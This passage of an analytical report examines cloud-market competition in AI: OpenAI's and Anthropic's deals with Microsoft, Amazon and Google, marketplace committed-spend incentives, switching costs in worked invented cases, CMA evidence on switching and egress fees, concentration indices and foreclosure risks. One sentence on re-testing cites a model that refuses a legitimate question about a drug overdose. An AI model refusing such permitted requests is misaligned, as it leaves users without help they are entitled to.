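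Microsoft probably also earns money from OpenAI's sales on other clouds. The joint statement in February said that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft had always included revenue from partnerships with other cloud providers, and the April amendment left the percentage unchanged. If the payments still include that revenue, Microsoft gets a small part of what an AWS customer pays for GPT-6 Astra, at least until the payments reach the cap.

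OpenAI's products must still ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Read literally, this wording requires both conditions to hold before OpenAI can launch elsewhere first. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, paraphrases the condition as Microsoft being "unable or unwilling", which would give OpenAI more freedom. The difference would matter if Microsoft wanted to host a product but did not yet have the capacity.

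### OpenAI on AWS and Google Cloud

OpenAI's models reached Bedrock in a limited preview the next day, and several became generally available over the summer. GPT-5.6 was released there in July, and Amazon let customers choose the region where it would process their data. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and customers do not have to share data with OpenAI to use it. A company that already kept its files on AWS no longer had to send text to Azure to use OpenAI's best models. It could also run Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through Bedrock.

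In February, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion paid initially and $35 billion when certain conditions were met. By August it had paid the whole amount and held about 5 percent of the company, according to Lee (2026), in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*. OpenAI expanded an existing $38 billion contract with AWS by $100 billion over eight years and promised to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon also became the only outside cloud provider allowed to sell Frontier, a narrower exclusive arrangement than the one OpenAI had just begun to leave.

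In December, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's in less than six months. This suggests that many AWS customers had wanted the models but had not been willing to go elsewhere for them. The claim comes from a seller and describes growth from zero, so it does not show that OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic on Bedrock.

On 21 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its leading models and Codex were also coming to Model Garden, Google Cloud's catalogue of models. *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026) describes the deal as another shift in the AI race, because Google's Gemini models compete directly with OpenAI's. A month later, OpenAI's head of partnerships said the Google business was just starting, with a few pilot customers.

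### Anthropic's commitments to Amazon and Google

Anthropic spread its business over several clouds before OpenAI did. In April 2026, it called Claude the only leading model available on all three hyperscalers (Anthropic, 2026), which was true until OpenAI's models arrived on Google Cloud. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips. This gives it some protection if one supplier falls short, but it has to keep its software working on three kinds of hardware.

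That month, Anthropic signed an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. It also promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, in return for up to five gigawatts of capacity. Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $20 billion later.

These contracts also affect where models run. Most of the capacity in the Google agreement will be in the United States. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon includes more inference in Europe and Asia. Whether a European hospital can run a new Claude model nearby may therefore depend on a capacity contract it had no part in negotiating.

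Microsoft began offering Claude in Foundry through a similar deal. In November 2025, Microsoft and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of Azure capacity and that Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

| Partnership | Provider's investment | Developer's promised spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion by October 2024 | $250 billion more on Azure, agreed in October 2025 |
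| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion in 2026 | $38 billion contract, expanded by $100 billion over eight years |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion by the end of 2024, $5 billion in April 2026, up to $20 billion later | More than $100 billion over ten years, agreed in April 2026 |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion by the end of 2023 | At least $3 billion under the earlier deal; several gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027 |

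The newer deals are less circular than those the FTC studied. Amazon's first $4 billion could have paid for Anthropic's entire original commitment. The 2026 commitment averages at least $10 billion a year, so the new $5 billion would cover about six months of it and the full $25 billion about two and a half years. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors. Customers can provide much of it, since Anthropic's revenue was running at over $30 billion a year in April 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's deal is closer to the original pattern because Amazon's $50 billion would cover the first four years of the $100 billion expansion.

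A long purchase commitment ties the developer to its supplier even after the investor's money has been spent. Anthropic can offer Claude on every cloud, but it has promised to buy a very large amount of AWS capacity whether or not its customers prefer AWS, so it has a strong interest in filling that capacity.

### How marketplaces steer application firms and their customers

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer their models on all three hyperscalers, so a customer's choice of model no longer dictates its choice of cloud as it once did. Budgets and existing contracts have more influence, mainly through cloud marketplaces, which are online catalogues of other companies' software that customers pay for through their cloud bills.

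Suppose an insurer has committed to spend $10 million on AWS over three years. Near the end of the period it has spent $8 million, and it must pay AWS the remaining $2 million even if it buys nothing more. It wants an AI tool that costs $1.5 million. If it buys the tool directly from the vendor, it pays $3.5 million in total, including the shortfall. If it buys the tool through AWS's marketplace and the whole price counts toward its commitment, it pays only the $2 million it already owed, so the tool is effectively free. A competing tool at half the price, sold only on Google's marketplace, would cost the insurer $750,000 more.

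The advantage disappears if the insurer was going to use up its commitment anyway. Providers also decide which purchases count, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace* says only that "eligible" spending will count. If a provider counts only software that runs in its own cloud, an application firm has to host its product there to offer customers this saving.

OpenAI sells through cloud marketplaces to reach the providers' "committed customers with large budgets", according to Colleen Kapase, who runs its partnerships (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive 'Scale'*). Purchases of OpenAI's models through Google's marketplace count toward customers' Google commitments, and American customers can spend prepaid Oracle credits on the models. John Peterson, chief technology officer of the security company Sophos, said in Newsroom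 America's *ChatGPT Enterprise Launches in AWS Marketplace* (2026) that using existing AWS commitments "removes friction that often slows enterprise AI adoption". Neither Kapase nor Peterson gave a better price or better security as the reason to buy through a marketplace, although Kapase did say that customers are comfortable with the controls in their existing clouds.

As with Claude Platform on AWS, the company that sends the bill may not be the one that runs the software. A customer that buys ChatGPT Enterprise through AWS gets the same product that OpenAI sells directly. A customer that wants AWS to run the model needs OpenAI's models on Bedrock instead. A purchasing department that sees only one AWS invoice could easily miss the difference.

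Cloud providers can attract uncommitted customers with credits and free engineering work. In December 2026, AWS and OpenAI offered selected organisations in essential services $50,000 each in AWS credits, up to a total of $25 million. According to *AWS·오픈AI, 보안 AI 협력 강화⋯취약점 대응에 최대 2500만달러 지원* (최, 2026), engineers from both companies will also work together inside customers' systems. The customer keeps control of its data, and the finished application stays in its AWS account when the engineers leave. This is useful, particularly for a hospital or water company with few engineers of its own, but the application will keep running on AWS unless someone later pays to move it.

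Application firms get similar encouragement through joint selling, in which the cloud provider's salespeople help sell a partner's product. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent 2026* that AWS has combined joint marketing, joint selling and its funding for partners' advertising in one system. A small software company may gain more from an introduction by AWS's salespeople than from cheaper computing. To get that help from three providers, it usually has to build and sell on three clouds.

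The application firm's customers then inherit its choice. Box, for example, manages documents for more than 115,000 organisations. In Amazon's announcement of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, Box's chief technology officer, Ben Kus, praised agents "all running on the cloud we already trust". Kus did not describe a finished Box product, but if Box builds its agents this way, its customers' documents will pass through AWS, whatever cloud those customers use themselves.

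The provider can also influence which model the application uses. FTC staff's list of open questions includes how cloud providers might steer customers to their own models over those of other developers, including their partners. Each hyperscaler decides how to present its own models beside the ones it resells.

### Who decided where the data went

Harvey, which makes legal software, built its early product on OpenAI's models running on Azure. At the time, companies using OpenAI's API could not choose another cloud, so OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft determined which company processed the lawyers' text.

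Harvey has since added AWS, Google and Anthropic as suppliers, and a law firm's location setting now helps decide which of them runs Claude. But the firm can choose only among suppliers that Harvey has a contract with. If a client or regulator insisted on processing in Germany, for instance, Harvey could comply only if one of its suppliers ran a suitable model there.

EU data protection law gives customers some say over such lists. A company that processes personal data for customers must tell them when it plans to add or replace a subcontractor, and they may object. An objection has little force if the customer's only alternative is to give up the product.

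For Asia-Pacific, Legora stores files in Australia but may run inference elsewhere, probably because the cloud providers did not offer every model with enough capacity in Australia. A partnership need not have required this arrangement. A customer that must keep its text in the country would have to ask for a smaller choice of models.

Public rules mattered more in Germany. In September 2025 SAP, the German business software company, and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for the country's public sector planned for 2026. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud would run it in Germany on Microsoft's Azure technology. SAP planned to expand Delos's infrastructure to 4,000 AI chips.

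The plan had a German operator and German data centres because German public bodies have strict requirements for data protection and national control. The service would use Microsoft's technology because of earlier partnerships. SAP had already built Delos on Azure to offer Microsoft's software to the German government, and OpenAI's API was still exclusive to Azure when the companies announced the plan. A ministry using the service would keep its data in Germany but would still depend on two American companies, one for the model and one for the cloud software.

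## Lock-in and the cost of changing provider

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are available on all three hyperscalers, so a company could in principle move its AI work to whichever cloud offered the best terms. But very few companies change cloud provider. Some stay because they already have the best deal available to them, and others because they are locked in. Lock-in is hard to measure because both groups look the same in a provider's sales records.

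### The condition for lock-in

Suppose a rival's offer would save a customer S₁ in the first year, S₂ in the second, and so on until year n. The customer discounts later savings at an annual rate r, because money it has today could earn a return in the meantime. It is locked in when it would save something by moving, but

S₁/(1 + r) + S₂/(1 + r)² + … + Sₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ < C.

The left-hand side is the present value of the savings. C is the switching cost, meaning everything the customer pays or loses only because it moves. Better service also counts as a saving if the customer can put a price on it.

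Some large expenses are not switching costs under this definition. If a hospital's supplier will retire its current model in six months, the hospital has to test a new model whether or not it changes supplier. Only the cost of the extra testing that changing supplier would require belongs in C.

### What an AI customer has to pay for or rebuild

Cloud providers charge egress fees by the gigabyte for data that leaves their network. A customer that leaves before using up its committed spend also pays for services it never receives. Hogg and Bulla (2026) point out in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* that a departing customer may also pay two providers while the old and new systems run side by side, and buy duplicate software licences.

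When a company changes cloud provider, its engineers have to rewrite the parts of each application that depend on the old cloud. Calling a model through a different API is usually a small change, but permissions take longer. A hospital on AWS may have thousands of rules about which employee or program can open which records. Azure organises such rules differently, so engineers moving the hospital there have to rewrite them and check, for example, that a temporary clerk can't open psychiatric notes. Staff who train or tune models also have to learn new tools, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon each sell their own.

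A company that fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on its own examples, may be unable to move the tuned model to another provider. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025) cites the French competition authority's finding that those who fine-tune with a cloud provider's proprietary tools may get access only to the model's outputs. The company still has its examples and can use them to tune another model, but it has to pay for the computing and check the results again.

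Many companies let a model search their documents, and changing provider can force them to rebuild the search index. To build the index, an embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When someone asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and retrieves the passages with the closest numbers. Another embedding model would assign entirely different numbers, so its version of the question couldn't be matched to the old index. A company that loses access to its embedding model therefore has to convert every document again. It can avoid this by choosing an open-weight embedding model, which it can run in any cloud.

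Agents also rely on stored state, which a service such as OpenAI and Amazon's stateful runtime keeps for the customer. A customer might be able to export its text but not resume a task, such as a half-finished insurance claim, on another platform.

Code written for one maker's chips matters only to customers that run the model themselves. Programming languages such as OpenAI's Triton are meant to let developers write code once for several makers' chips. But Meyers and Bourreau say such tools have fallen short of their potential, partly because chip companies implement them differently.

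A company changing provider can easily leave re-testing out of its budget. Two models with equal benchmark scores can perform differently on the company's own cases. For example, one may put dates in the wrong format or refuse a legitimate question about a drug overdose. Even the same model may need some testing on a new cloud, because the safety filters and default settings can differ.

### A worked case

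In an invented case, a publisher pays a cloud provider $6 million a year, and a rival offers to do the same work for $4.8 million. The publisher expects the saving of $1.2 million a year to last three years and uses a discount rate of 10 percent. If each saving arrives at the end of the year, the present value is

1.2 × (1/1.1 + 1/1.21 + 1/1.331) = 2.98, or $2.98 million.

Moving would cost $4.435 million, all of it upfront. The publisher is therefore about $1.45 million better off staying. The table shows how its decision would change if each cost disappeared.

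| Cost of moving | Amount | Total without it | Would the publisher move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress fees | $35,000 | $4.400 million | No |
| Re-indexing documents | $100,000 | $4.335 million | No |
| Re-testing | $800,000 | $3.635 million | No |
| Engineering | $1.5 million | $2.935 million | Yes, barely |
| Unspent commitment | $2 million | $2.435 million | Yes |

Abolishing egress fees would not change the publisher's decision to stay. If the old provider released the publisher from its commitment, moving would leave the publisher about $550,000 better off. Lower engineering costs could also make moving worthwhile, but they would have to fall by about 97 percent if nothing else changed. Cutting both engineering and re-testing costs by two-thirds would also be enough.

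The condition also gives the highest price the old provider can charge before the publisher leaves. Spread over three years at 10 percent, a switching cost of $4.435 million is equivalent to $1.78 million a year, so the old provider can charge up to that much more than its rival. Abolishing egress fees lowers this premium by only $14,000 a year, while releasing the publisher from its commitment lowers it to $980,000 a year.

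The move could become worthwhile in other ways. The rival could offer credits worth slightly more than $1.45 million. The publisher could also wait until its commitment runs out, which gives the old provider a good reason to offer a new discount before then. If the savings lasted five years instead of three, their present value would be $4.55 million, enough to cover the cost of moving. But AI prices change so quickly that few companies could count on a particular saving for five years.

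### How often customers change cloud

The best evidence on switching comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. Its *Summary of final decision* (2025) reports that less than 1 percent of customers change provider each year.

The CMA's *Appendix H* explains how staff measured this. They collected customer lists from AWS, Microsoft and Google, leaving out anyone who spent less than about $1,000 a year, and matched the names across the lists. They counted a customer as having switched if it met two tests:

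1. Its spending with one provider fell by at least 85 percent in a year.
2. Its spending with the others rose by at least 60 percent of that reduction. A customer that cut its Microsoft spending by $10,000, for example, had to spend at least $6,000 more elsewhere.

In 2022, only 41 of 47,031 customers (0.09 percent) met both tests. The results for 2020 and 2021 were similar. Those who switched were mostly small customers, and they accounted for at most 0.13 percent of revenue in any year.

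These figures are probably too low. The CMA missed customers whose names differed too much between lists, and those who moved to or from a smaller provider such as Oracle. It could also have missed moves that took more than a year, which are most likely among large customers with complicated systems. But even if the true number were ten times higher, fewer than one customer in a hundred would move each year.

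Low switching does not prove lock-in, because satisfied customers stay too. In the CMA's *Appendix O*, some large customers said they had never considered moving because their provider met their needs or they had only recently adopted the cloud. One was broadly satisfied at first but later saw its provider push commercial terms that increased lock-in. The CMA concluded that many customers think the costs of moving outweigh the benefits. This is close to the formal condition for lock-in, but the CMA did not estimate those costs and benefits for each customer.

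Many large customers use a second cloud without leaving the first. The CMA's *Appendix I* found that 7.5 percent of customers used at least two of the three hyperscalers in 2023, and that these customers accounted for 40.8 percent of spending. Of all customers spending over $20 million a year, 50 to 60 percent used at least two, compared with about 2 percent of those spending less than $10,000. Customers with two clouds spent about 80 percent of their money on the main one.

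A second cloud can give a customer bargaining power over new projects, even if its old ones are too expensive to move. But the CMA counted customers as using more than one cloud if they spent more than $1,000 on each, including groups whose subsidiaries had chosen different providers. Such a group might be no more able to move an existing system than a company with one cloud.

Cloud providers dispute the CMA's conclusions. AWS told Computer Weekly that the final report "disregards clear evidence of robust competition". One provider pointed out to the CMA that its existing customers had issued most of the tenders it took part in between 2009 and 2021, which suggests they were willing to consider rivals. The CMA replied that most customers buy cloud services without a competitive tender, perhaps in some cases because they see only one credible supplier. This is a good reason not to generalise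 from the tenders, but it does not show that the customers who held them were locked in.

### How much egress fees matter

The egress fees customers pay are a poor guide to whether the fees deter switching, because a customer that stays with its provider to avoid them pays nothing. In *Appendix M*, the CMA therefore calculated what UK customers would pay if they moved all their data once. It multiplied the amount of data each customer stored by the provider's list price for egress and compared the result with the customer's annual cloud bill.

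The published results are ranges because the exact figures are confidential. The average customer would pay fees of no more than 5 percent of its annual bill in each year of a three-year contract, or less than 10 percent if it paid all the fees in one year. Depending on the provider, 70 to 90 percent of customers would pay under 5 percent of one year's bill. Under a tenth of customers would pay at least 15 percent.

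Microsoft and AWS objected that large customers negotiate discounts and that an average weighted by spending would be lower. The CMA accepted that discounts would reduce its estimates but kept the simple average because it wanted to know how customers of every size fared. It also argued that comparing the fees with the whole cloud bill understates their effect on projects that involve a lot of data.

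Hogg and Bulla, of the Foundation for American Innovation, think waiving the fees achieves almost nothing. They cite a report for the European Commission that put the cost of one-off transfers at less than 1 percent of yearly cloud spending. The free-transfer programmes that hyperscalers introduced in 2024, ahead of new EU rules, also suited few customers. AWS required customers to move everything within 60 days, but companies tend to move slowly and often want to move only part of their data.

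In research that the CMA commissioned from Jigsaw, customers mentioned technical difficulties more often than egress fees as a reason not to move. One customer told the CMA that egress fees had never exceeded 0.5 percent of its monthly bill and that the main burden of moving was time and effort. But another, which was moving from Google to AWS, told Jigsaw that the fees affected which data it took. For most customers, egress fees seem too small to determine whether they leave, though the fees can matter to those with very large archives.

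Egress fees matter more when a company uses two clouds together, because it pays them repeatedly. The CMA estimated that a mid-sized customer sending half its stored data to another cloud every month would typically spend between 5 and 30 percent of its monthly bill on them. One customer bought AWS's backup service, even though it lacked some features, because sending the data elsewhere would have cost too much.

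Using a language model in another cloud requires transferring far less data. A company that sends a million prompts a day, each with 100 kilobytes of text, transfers 100 gigabytes. At an illustrative price of five cents a gigabyte, that costs $5 a day. Transferring video, or keeping a database synchronised in both clouds, would cost much more.

Regulators have also disagreed about commitments. In 2023 the *Cloud services market study final report* from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, warned that the structure of discounts for committed spend could encourage customers to use a single cloud. Two years later the CMA found that the discounts influenced where customers placed their work but did not harm competition, because rival providers could profitably compete against them. The publisher's case is compatible with both views. Its commitment stops it from moving at the rival's first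 price, but the rival can win its business with credits if the rival expects to earn the money back.

By October 2026 AWS and Microsoft had dropped fees for customers moving their data to another provider, connected their data centres directly to Google's, and offered AI tools to help with a move (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move whole systems from one cloud to another. On 19 November it asked cloud developers for evidence about access management and Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines (CMA, 2026, *Business software and cloud services*). The CMA has thus shifted its attention from data transfer fees towards the engineering work, which costs the publisher more than 40 times as much.

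### Lock-in to a cloud, a model or an agent platform

A company can change its AI model or its cloud provider without changing the other. An agent platform, which stores agents' work and connects the agents to the company's systems, can be harder to replace than either.

| Component | New cloud, same model | New model, same cloud | New agent platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress fees | Yes | No | Only if data changes cloud |
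| Unspent commitment | Yes | Not if the new model counts toward it | Only if the bill goes to another cloud |
| Interfaces and permissions | Most need rewriting | Few changes | Agents' permissions and connections need rewriting |
| Fine-tuned closed model | Usually lost | Lost | Kept if the new platform can use it |
| Search index | Kept if the embedding model is available | Kept if the embedding model stays the same | Lost if it cannot be exported |
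| Agent state | At risk if the cloud stores it | Usually kept | At risk |
| Chip-specific code | Rewritten if the customer runs the model on different chips | Partly rewritten if the customer runs the model | Usually unaffected |
| Re-testing | Some | Extensive | Extensive |

A wide choice of models on a platform doesn't make the platform easier to leave. Suppose an insurer's AI agents are handling 40,000 open claims on a platform that offers five models. The insurer can try another model on a few hundred claims and switch back if the results are poor. To leave the platform, it has to either transfer the history of every open claim or let the old agents finish their claims while new ones take over incoming work.

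Usage history can have a similar effect. Meyers and Bourreau note that a service may learn from a customer's past requests and improve its answers, so a customer who switches would get worse answers at first. They suggest that rules letting customers transfer their history could be justified. The history would help only if the new service could use it.

### Whether models are easy to replace

The case against worrying about lock-in to models is fairly strong. A company that reaches several models through one managed service can often replace one by changing a setting and adjusting its prompts. Harvey went from using only OpenAI's models to offering Anthropic's and Google's as well. Model developers also frequently overtake one another, so a company with good automated tests can benefit from each new release.

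Meyers and Bourreau find limited evidence that hyperscalers have unduly constrained AI developers' choices, and argue that their money and computing capacity have made it easier for new developers to enter the market. Eight of the 13 developers in their table, which draws mainly on CMA data, used more than one cloud provider. OpenAI, for example, used Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Meyers and Bourreau also warn that making clouds more alike to help customers switch might discourage providers from developing new features.

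The think tank CERRE ran the project with support from Amazon and Microsoft, although the authors say their conclusions are their own. The table is useful evidence that developers can spread their work across providers, but not that they can move it cheaply, since a developer may use one cloud for training and another for serving customers. OpenAI's experience is also a poor guide to a hospital's, because a hospital lacks OpenAI's engineers and bargaining power.

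Neither the CMA nor Meyers and Bourreau measured how often businesses replace one developer's model with another's. The CMA's method could not detect these changes, because a company that replaced Claude with GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock would remain an AWS customer with a similar bill. OpenAI's rapid growth on Bedrock does not show how often they happen either, because some customers may have added its models for new projects and kept Claude in the old ones. Measuring this would require tracking applications already in use and recording how many switched to another developer's model each year, and at what cost.

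The argument that models are easy to replace is therefore most convincing for new projects and for routine tasks with answers that software can check. It is weaker for a fine-tuned medical model that took months to test. It also has little bearing on lock-in to the cloud, because customers mostly choose a cloud provider for reasons other than AI. In 2025 the CMA found that AI played only a limited role in that choice, though it expected the role to grow.

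### Whether private hosting reduces lock-in

Private hosting reduces lock-in most when the customer holds the weights. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own servers can copy the result to any machine with enough memory. It also avoids re-testing when a supplier retires a model. Amazon's on-premises Claude gives customers much less freedom, because they can easily move only between their own building and Bedrock.

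A company that buys its own machines can be locked in by the money it has already spent. In another invented case, a bank expects heavy use and buys servers for $3 million. They will last three years and cost $600,000 a year to run. Demand turns out lower than expected, and a cloud provider would do all the work for $1.2 million a year. Over three years, the cloud would have cost $3.6 million, compared with $4.8 million for the servers. But once the bank has bought the servers, keeping them costs only another $1.8 million. Moving to the cloud would cost $1.8 million more than that, so it saves money only if the bank can sell the servers for more than the difference.

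The bank is not locked in under the formal condition, because it would save nothing by moving unless it could sell the servers at a good price. Its mistake was expensive, but no cloud provider can exploit it by raising prices. The makers of the chips and software have more power over the bank, especially when the servers need replacing and the bank's code runs on only one maker's chips.

Few organisations use enough computing to justify buying the hardware. Meyers and Bourreau name Samsung and Meta among the small number of AI developers large enough to supply their own computing. However, they report industry expectations that big companies will increasingly run inference on their own infrastructure. A smaller organisation can rent space in an outside data centre or rent chips from a specialist cloud.

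The customer also needs staff who can maintain the system. The CMA lists a lack of transferable skills among staff as a barrier to changing cloud provider, and a system that two engineers have built around one company's servers can require even more specialised knowledge. If both engineers leave, that company may have full legal rights to the weights but no one who can install a security update.

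A customer can avoid some of these difficulties by renting chips in an ordinary cloud and running an open-weight model there in containers. The cloud provider bears the risk that the hardware will become obsolete, and the customer can start the same containers in another cloud if it has compatible chips. Transferring all 1.1 terabytes of Ergo's weights would cost only about $55 at five cents a gigabyte. The customer would still need to rebuild the permissions and the connections to its other systems.

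## Market concentration and the arguments over harm to competition

A customer that can afford to leave its cloud provider may still have few better alternatives if a handful of companies make most of the sales. But companies can also grow large by charging less or offering better services than their rivals, so a high market share is weak evidence of harm to competition by itself. Competition authorities therefore ask how concentrated a market is and, separately, whether the largest companies act to keep rivals out.

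### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. One company with 30 percent of the market adds 900 points, while three companies with 10 percent each add a total of 300.

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports shares of business spending on cloud infrastructure from July to September 2026, using figures from Synergy Research Group, a market research company.

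| Company | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 16% | 256 |
| Alibaba | 4% | 16 |
| Oracle | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceX | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | 2% each | 12 |
| All others | 22% in total, about 1% or less each | About 22 at most |
| Total | 100% | About 1,370 |

The three hyperscalers contribute 1,293 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. They contributed 1,421 points in the last quarter of 2025, when Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* put their shares at 28, 21 and 14 percent. If no other company had more than 5 percent of the market, the index that quarter was at most about 1,600.

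In the United States, the Department of Justice and the FTC call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, they presume a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. ION Analytics points out that a merger between two of six equal companies would meet both conditions, because it would raise the index from 1,667 to about 2,222. The guidelines restored the pre-2010 threshold, according to *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Quillian and Nabili, 2025). The second Trump administration kept the guidelines when it took office, The Global Legal Post reports.

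The cloud market's concentration index is well below 1,800. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' market shares. If Google bought Oracle's cloud business, the index would rise by 128 points to about 1,500, and the agencies would not presume harm. They would presume harm if Microsoft bought Google Cloud, which would raise the index by 608 points to almost 2,000.

The guidelines are for judging mergers, and a low score does not prove that a market works well. The index also leaves out investments and supply contracts, so it counts Anthropic as an independent competitor of AWS, although Amazon owns part of Anthropic and rents it many of the machines that run Claude.

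### Which market to measure

These shares cover everything from email servers to AI chips. To find out whether AI computing is a market of its own, competition economists imagine that one company controlled all of it and raised the price by about 5 percent. If the increase lost money because too many customers switched to something else, the market must be wider. The answer can differ between customers. A developer training a large model needs thousands of AI chips linked together and could not use ordinary servers instead. A hospital running a small model might buy its own machine.

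AI computing appears to be much more concentrated than the cloud as a whole. According to figures cited by Meyers and Bourreau, the hyperscalers have about 75 percent of the public cloud sector but almost all of its new AI projects. If three companies share 95 percent of a market, its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is at least 3,000, however they divide that share. But the AI figures count projects, so a chatbot pilot may count as much as a training contract worth billions. They also leave out companies that use their own machines. Of the 13 AI developers in Meyers and Bourreau's table, 11 used at least one hyperscaler and six used Oracle or CoreWeave.

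Chip supply is even more concentrated. Jackson and Hogg (2025), in *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), report that Nvidia supplies over 80 percent of the graphics processors used for AI. That share alone would add at least 6,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. TSMC said in 2024 that its technology went into 99 percent of the world's AI chips. Jackson and Hogg warn that they did not test whether these categories are true economic markets. The Nvidia figure, for example, leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Sales figures also don't show who owns the chips, which matters more to a developer looking for somewhere to train a model.

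Access to models is the least concentrated of these possible markets, at least by the number of products. Microsoft's catalogue alone had more than 1,700 models in 2025, but a customer that needs one of the best models has far fewer to choose from.

### What customers can gain from an integrated provider

A company that owns several layers can coordinate them better and has more reason to invest in each. Jackson and Hogg add that it can avoid charging two markups.

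Assume that one cloud provider sells computing to one model developer, that production costs nothing, and that customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P dollars. If the two companies set their prices separately, the provider does best by charging the developer $50 a unit. The developer then does best by charging customers $75, and it sells 25 units. A company that owned both businesses would charge $50 and sell 50 units. Customers would pay a third less, yet the combined profit would rise from $1,875 to $2,500.

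Customers gain this much only because both companies started as monopolies. If many providers competed to rent out computing, they would already have driven its price down, leaving little extra markup to remove. A hyperscaler therefore cannot easily argue both that AI computing is fiercely competitive and that its integration saves customers from double markups.

### Withholding computing from rival developers

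A cloud provider with its own models could refuse to rent chips to a competing developer, charge it more, or make it wait. Economists call this foreclosure. It harms customers only if four things are true:

1. The developer needs more chips than it can afford to own.
2. It cannot get them elsewhere in time.
3. The provider gains more from weakening the developer than it loses in rent.
4. Customers end up with higher prices or worse models.

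Nearly all developers meet the first condition, and shortages make the second plausible. Jackson and Hogg cite CMA evidence that the supply of AI chips had fallen short of demand for three years, and that late deliveries from Nvidia in 2024 reduced one cloud provider's expected AI revenue for 2025. During a shortage, a provider can hold a rival back by serving its own researchers first, without refusing to supply the rival. Participants at an OECD meeting in December 2025 described access to computing as a central source of competitive advantage, according to the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026).

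The third condition is harder to meet. Suppose a provider makes a profit of $40 million a year by renting chips to a developer whose customers spend $300 million a year. If the provider stopped renting to the developer and made 30 cents on every dollar that moved to its own model, it would have to win $133 million of that spending, or 44 percent, to replace the lost profit. If the developer could rent from Oracle instead, few customers would move, and the provider would lose the $40 million and gain little. A provider that owned shares in the developer would lose on those too. Jackson and Hogg cite research suggesting that a dominant company may still accept a loss now in return for weaker competition later, so a one-year calculation understates the incentive.

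So far developers have found other suppliers. OpenAI signed a $300 billion contract with Oracle, and Google has agreed to supply Anthropic with TPU capacity even though its Gemini competes with Claude. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and reportedly gave it and other small providers access to a new chip before AWS got it. The hyperscalers' combined share rose from 61 to 63 percent in the two years to autumn 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), but was back at 61 percent a year later. Over that year, quarterly spending with other providers rose from about $40 billion to $66 billion.

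Some of the new companies are less independent than this growth suggests. Microsoft agreed to rent up to $20 billion of computing from Nebius, a specialist cloud, so part of Nebius's revenue comes from a hyperscaler. Nvidia promised that through 2032 it would buy any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many newcomers will struggle to become profitable and that he expects consolidation.

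Cloud providers therefore seem unlikely to refuse outright to supply a major developer. A more serious possibility is that they would quietly favour some customers during a shortage, which would be hard to detect because outsiders cannot see the waiting lists.

### Favouring a provider's own models

A hyperscaler could list its own models first in its catalogue, make one the default or include it free with another service. This damages competition if customers choose the hyperscaler's model without comparing it with others, cannot easily get a rival's model another way, and leave the rival with too little revenue to keep up. A customer that accepts the default and gets an equally good model loses little.

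Some authorities fear what Meyers and Bourreau call an "open first, closed later" strategy, in which a provider attracts customers with a wide choice of models and later pushes them towards its own. Meyers and Bourreau found no evidence of it in 2025. The hyperscalers were adding other companies' models, and had a financial incentive to do so, because a wide catalogue helped their business of renting out computing, which was very profitable, while selling models was not.

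The end of OpenAI's exclusivity strengthens their case, since even Google, a direct competitor, has agreed to resell OpenAI's models. But a provider that planned to close its catalogue to rivals later would also offer their models today. The current choice of models is good for customers, but it is weak evidence of what the hyperscalers will do when growth slows.

Meyers and Bourreau are more concerned about a provider tying an AI service to an older product that already dominates its market. Jackson and Hogg note that the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for bundling a media player with Windows, and Google €4.34 billion for tying its search engine and browser to Android. But IBM won a case in the 1970s over combining memory with its processors, because the court accepted that the combined design was technically better. An AI assistant in a word processor could resemble either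 the bundling that was fined or IBM's combined design. Meyers and Bourreau compare such features to the camera in a smartphone, which became part of the product, and to phone apps, which outside companies could supply.

### Using partners' confidential information

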